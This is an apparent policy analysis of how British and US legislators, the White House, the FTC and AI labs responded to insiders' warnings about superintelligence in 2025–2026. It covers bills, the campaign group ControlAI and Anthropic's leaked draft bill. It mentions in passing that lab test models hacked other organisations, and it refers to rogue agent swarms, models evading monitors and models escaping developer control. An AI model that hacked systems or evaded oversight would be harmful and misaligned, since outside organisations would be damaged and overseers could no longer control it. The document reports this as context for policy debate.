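In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI sought access to legislators by asking them for it directly. Its staff are campaigners, not lab insiders, and they bring legislators warnings that many have missed. In California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that most lawmakers still hadn't heard of superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that García Martínez briefed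 more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI asked legislators to sign a statement on the risk from superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) counts 125 signers by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. Of these signers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 members of the Commons, or 7%, had signed. Fortune (2026) reported that by July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading the campaign's call for the government to treat superintelligence as a security threat.

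Meetings seem to have worked far better than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits with only 5 to 10 signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings produced about three signatures for every four held. This comparison overstates the advantage of meetings, because a politician who agrees to one is probably already interested. Most of the figures also come from ControlAI itself.

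ControlAI says that, besides gathering signatures, its campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. British MPs from several parties tabled an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. These proposals reach the third rung of the ladder from mention to enforcement. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law, so they may not get much further.

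ControlAI first raised awareness and later argued for a ban, according to its report *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). A signature from the early stage therefore shouldn't count as support for Sobel's bill.

### Measuring legislators' attention

Nobody appears to have published a good count of how often members of Congress or Parliament mention extinction from AI. The closest study is probably Schiff's, described earlier, which predates most of the insiders' warnings. The analysis of ControlAI's campaign counts signatures and compares the total with those of other British campaigns. This reasonably measures a campaign's reach, but not what the signers will do when a bill comes up.

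Counting legislators' speeches about AI risk would take more than a keyword search. At the June 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a film clip and warned of a "rogue AI army". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development. A search for words like "rogue" or "extinction" would find Krishnamoorthi's warning but miss Moran's question, even though Moran co-sponsored the kill-switch bill a year later. Researchers would have to read the passages and record what danger each speaker meant, what they proposed and whose evidence they cited. They would also need to divide the count by the total number of AI mentions, since legislators now talk about AI far more than they did in 2023.

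A campaign could test whether briefings change anything by inviting a randomly chosen half of legislators this year and the rest next year. Researchers could then compare the questions, amendments and votes of everyone in the two halves, including those who declined to meet. This would avoid the bias that arises because the legislators who accept are the most interested. Even with all 650 members of the Commons, the test would detect only fairly large effects. If 5% of the uninvited half raised the subject in a year, about 11% of the invited half would have to raise it for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

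## What Washington did after the September 2026 warnings

On 10 August 2026, four weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their main reason was that test models at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations, and that Anthropic had failed to notice for months. They also feared mass unemployment, and cited AI chief executives' predictions of it. They didn't mention any warning from lab employees, although more than a thousand employees had published one two weeks earlier.

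The White House had started earlier still, on 2 June, when President Trump signed an order asking labs to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). By August officials had a framework for vetting those models. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that they planned to show it only to a select group of companies. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked Trump to publish it. The letter is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, but the two are probably unconnected because coalitions seldom agree on a text overnight.

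Congress also had three bills on frontier AI before Coxon spoke out. Much of what Washington did that autumn therefore continued work that incidents or the technology had prompted.

### The first week

The warnings changed how Congress discussed the danger. Solender found that dozens of members called for urgent action, most of them Democrats and a handful Republicans. One of the Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Another, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence, even though he was already co-sponsoring the kill-switch bill.

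The insiders probably caused these statements, since members made them within three days and many were clearly responding to the insiders. But a statement is only a mention, the lowest level on the scale from mention to enforcement. Solender described federal lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

The most practical new idea was a select committee, a temporary panel with members from both parties that would study AI full time. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one publicly, and Representative Ted Lieu had pitched the idea privately to his party's House leaders. Some members disliked it because the panel would intrude on existing committees' jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, hadn't decided whether to create one if his party won the majority.

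The senior Democrat who had said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," also supported the committee. This lawmaker thought it would be a waste for their own staff to study AI in depth when a special panel could do it for them. So a warning can win support for a modest step from someone who doesn't believe it. A select committee is easy for such a person to back because it doesn't commit anyone to a view of the danger.

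### Old bills and a new one

Four bills got most of the attention in September, and three of them were older than Coxon's post.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do | Furthest rung by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | September 2025 | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Bill |
| Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill | July 2026 | Require labs to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models | Bill |
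| Trahan–Obernolte FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size | Bill, possibly a committee vote |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 23 September 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI | Bill |

The entry for the FRONTIER Act is uncertain. According to Saxena, one of the bills that House committees approved over the summer would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit rules, which fits the FRONTIER Act. If it is the same bill, it had reached the fourth rung, but only in committee.

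Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the doomsday warnings had given new life to the existing proposals. The sponsors certainly promoted them harder, but it is less clear that the warnings won them votes, because none of these bills came to the floor.

#### The Hawley–Blumenthal letter

A week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their evaluation bill. In the passages Solender quotes, they based their case on what AI systems had done. They wrote that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking public websites had removed lingering doubts about the agents' ability to damage the country's cyber infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

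The two senators knew about insiders' warnings from questioning William Saunders and Helen Toner two years earlier. But in dial tests that summer, an admitted break-in had seemed to persuade conservatives more than an insider's forecast did, and Hawley needed to persuade other Republicans.

The letter's argument rested on the incidents, but the resignations may have influenced its timing. Hawley and Blumenthal could have demanded a vote in August, when the Hugging Face break-in was already widely known, and they may have waited for a week when their colleagues were frightened.

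#### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had made their proposal public the week before Coxon's post, so he can't have given them the idea. They released the bill's text two weeks after the post. As Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

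The definition of superintelligence in this summary covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one with enough capability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts would be hard to apply. AI already outperforms people at some intellectual tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks a system must do better than people to qualify. The second part describes the danger better, but nobody can test for that capability directly. A regulator would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into a network or evade its monitors, and experts would disagree about how far to extrapolate from the results.

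The bill attracted unusually direct support from inside the labs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed it by name. Scholz said he wasn't speaking for his employer and called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both still worked for companies whose plans the bill would make illegal. Their endorsements are therefore considerably stronger evidence of what they were willing to risk than the signatures their colleagues put on a July statement that the labs themselves supported.

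It may have done little for the bill's chances. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that couldn't agree even on much weaker rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal, which had a Republican sponsor and would have required far less, didn't get a vote either.

### What blocked a vote

The House recess alone is a poor explanation for why neither chamber appears to have passed any of the frontier AI bills by 4 December. When Coxon posted, the House had only a few working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the elections. But Johnson planned to use some of those days for a bill on data centres, the AI issue that worried many voters most, and the House came back in November.

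Johnson's own view mattered more, since the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor. He told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes, so even a willing majority leader would have needed support from both parties.

The next day Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He compared it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. A member of Congress who backed an AI safety bill would now be opposing the president, and Trump could veto anything that passed.

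Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took a warning against the companies' own interests as a sign that something was wrong rather than as evidence of sincerity. He added that China's president had said his country would do nothing to hinder AI. For Trump, that settled the matter, but the July signers gave the same reason for wanting an international agreement.

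David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people to get regulation that suited it, and in September 2026 he blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported. Confirmation from Anthropic's staff made Coxon more convincing to journalists, but it probably made him less convincing to someone who already thought the company was running a campaign.

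The doubters included the senior Democrat who thought extreme predictions damage a person's credibility, but that view had little effect on the legislative calendar in September, when Democrats controlled neither chamber. The opposition of Johnson and Trump is the obstacle easiest to connect to the lack of a vote, because either of them, unlike anyone else on this list, could have stopped a bill almost alone.

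### From "hoax" to accord

Fifteen days after his post, Trump met with the heads of the AI industry and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies would monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and make sure the models didn't hack into other systems. An internal team would check that those controls worked, an independent outsider would check them again, and a board committee would receive everyone's reports.

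The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow one day. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

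Insiders' warnings added to the pressure on Trump to do something, but it's hard to say how much. He hadn't accepted their judgement, and both accounts connect the accord to the run of incidents at the labs. Its clause about hacking is clearly a response to those incidents. The companies' chief executives had also spent September asking for oversight, and OpenAI had argued that labs needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate. The accord called for independent auditors two days after the Associated Press reported that argument. The simplest reading is that Trump, under pressure, accepted an offer the industry was already making.

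As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers gives an ordinary employee anywhere to take a concern. The board committee hears from the teams running the controls and from the auditors, so an engineer whose manager ignores a failed test is no better off. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers two days after signing.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The change could cause confusion because the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that might destroy humanity, while the government's new term covers even an ordinary chatbot. An opponent could say, with some official backing, that Sanders wants to ban AI.

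#### The task force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group told the labs to report incidents.

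On 3 December the task force and the six companies set a timetable for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| By | Each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

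The dates make the pledges easier to check, and journalists will be able to see in January which companies have named an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before any outsider had tested one of its models.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, which could already compel answers, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

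The agency was using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't need Congress. Of Washington's responses, this came closest to the top rung, though an investigation is only the beginning of enforcement. The agency started its investigation in the summer, when the incidents were already in the news, and Coxon's warning probably had nothing to do with that decision.

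Consumer protection law is poorly suited to the insiders' fears because it deals mainly with companies that harm or mislead their customers, and a lab can be honest about building something dangerous. The law is more useful against a lab that promises careful testing and then skips it. An employee's records of the skipped testing could help such a case far more than an employee's estimate that the chance of extinction is 10%.

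### What the labs proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic were unusual in being the source of the danger, of many of the warnings and of some of the proposed rules. In September, both companies' chief executives said their most powerful models were dangerous, and that governments should regulate such models and have independent testers examine them before release. OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. It had already argued for federal rules in 2024, when the alternative was a strict California bill.

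Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies needed to raise money. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought talk of extinction also drew attention away from military uses of AI, which already kill people.

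An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for years. That is true, but the answer didn't specify what kind of regulation the company wanted, which people learned in October.

#### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

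The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to reach the thresholds in California's SB 53 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the labs' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

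The researcher from the earlier example put the chance that releasing her model would lead to a disaster on that scale at about 1 in 670. If she convinced an evaluator, and the evaluator convinced the department, government lawyers would then have six weeks to persuade a judge that so unlikely a harm was imminent. They might well lose. A general warning that superintelligence could kill everyone within a decade would be even less likely to succeed, because the harm would not be legally imminent until it was too late to prevent.

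The draft angered safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it made a dangerous model much harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected self-certification to produce a race to the bottom, in which evaluators win business by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

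The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety or civil rights. Anthropic told lawmakers that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. That concession addresses the conflict with the states, but not obviously the court petition or the evaluators, which bothered the critics at least as much.

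#### Two charges of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators, or the people who write its rules, to serve its interests. Critics accuse the labs of this in two ways. The familiar charge is that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that burden its smaller rivals. Safety advocates instead suspect the company of using its reputation for caution to win rules that are too loose.

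The leaked draft is better evidence for the advocates. A company trying to burden its competitors with regulation would probably not make models so difficult to block, or let evaluators compete on leniency. A possible innocent explanation is that Anthropic wrote a bill it thought a Republican Congress could pass, and the bill's damage thresholds did match existing state law. But a lawmaker who had heard Anthropic's staff talk about extinction would have had reason to ask why its lawyers had written something so mild.

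The labs kept making proposals. In November Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and denied an Axios story that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". The Next Web reported that they suggested labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This is much closer than a court petition to what insiders had asked for. But the proposal is for an agreement among labs, and Altman and Brockman didn't offer a bill to enforce it.

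### The November leak

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most powerful models could be safely released. Axios had more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, some employees thought the problem was technical and fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

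Unlike Coxon's post, this was a leak, so readers couldn't judge what each source had given up or how much each one knew. The number of sources partly made up for that. The claims were also about existing systems, while Coxon had mostly talked about future ones.

Four senators responded within about a day, and *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected their statements. Mark Kelly of Arizona said that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm" and asked for independent examiners to be placed in the companies immediately. Sanders repeated his call for a pause. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Congress had to step up. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, as several House Democrats had done in September when they spoke of AI as a job for 2027.

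Kelly and Sanders relied on the insiders openly, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal had relied on incidents. Three of the four November senators are Democrats, and Sanders votes with them. Insiders' fears may now persuade mainly one party, and a letter meant for both may have to rely on something other than those fears. A few statements can't establish this, but it fits the partisan gap in the polls.

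Again, these were only mentions. Kelly's idea of independent examiners resembled an existing proposal, but the proposal's sponsors had published it five days before the Axios report, so the report can't have inspired it.

### Three stronger bills

That proposal, dated 19 November, was an outline for AI safety legislation from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December they had turned it into a draft called the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would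 let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet federal safety standards before internal or external use | A developer needs approval before each release | No binding federal safety standards |
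| Republican sponsor | Yes | No | Not formally |

None of these proposals would override stronger state laws. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte had proposed blocking many such laws for three years, and their July bill was still meant, according to its summary, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte is no longer formally on the bill, though she was still talking to him. The bill may have lost its Republican sponsor because it now protects those laws, but neither he nor Trahan has said so.

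The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models with the labs' consent, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause other people.

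The SAFE AI Act is the clearest sign that the July statement had some effect on legislation. Politicians had quoted the statement to support other things, but this is the first bill to deal with pacing directly. The resemblance could have other causes, since Amodei had used the same word in the title of his September essay. The employees had also wanted an international effort, and a US agency can bind only the companies under its jurisdiction.

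Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on pacing would take effect in September 2028, well into the period Coxon feared. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so in the meantime much would depend on who held that job. The act is still a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, so the strongest proposal in Congress counts as a mention on the ladder.

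### What the elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will then decide which bills get hearings and floor time, which removes the obstacle Johnson created. Casar's request for testimony from AI executives will go to leaders of his own party. Jeffries will have to decide about the select committee.

Congress has shown that it can question a technology executive quickly when it wants to. In the first days of December, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, at House and Senate hearings over whether his company's chips had reached China. Any hearings on the danger of losing control of AI will have to compete with that scandal for the same committees' time.

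After the elections, Trump can still veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so a safety law will need Republican support or a change of mind at the White House. There are some signs of Republican support. Moran argued in Transformer that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast, and Maloy has put her name to the strictest of the December proposals.

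The doubters within the new majority also become more important. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong is a ranking member, the minority party's leader on a committee, and ranking members usually become chairs when their party takes over. This lawmaker's opinion of extreme predictions didn't affect what Congress did in September, but from January it could determine whether the next insider gets a hearing.
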